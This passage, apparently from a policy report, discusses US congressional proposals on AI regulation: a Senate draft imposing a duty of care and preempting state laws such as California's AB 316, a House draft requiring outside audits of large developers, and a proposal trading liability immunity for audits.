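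Senate negotiators have also drafted a bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Depending on its final wording, it could displace statutes such as California's AB 316. A House discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would require large developers to undergo outside audits and penalise those that failed to comply (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, 2026, *Frequently Asked Questions*). Ball proposed giving developers immunity from victims' claims in exchange for accepting audits, but Congress would have much less reason to offer that immunity if it made audits compulsory.
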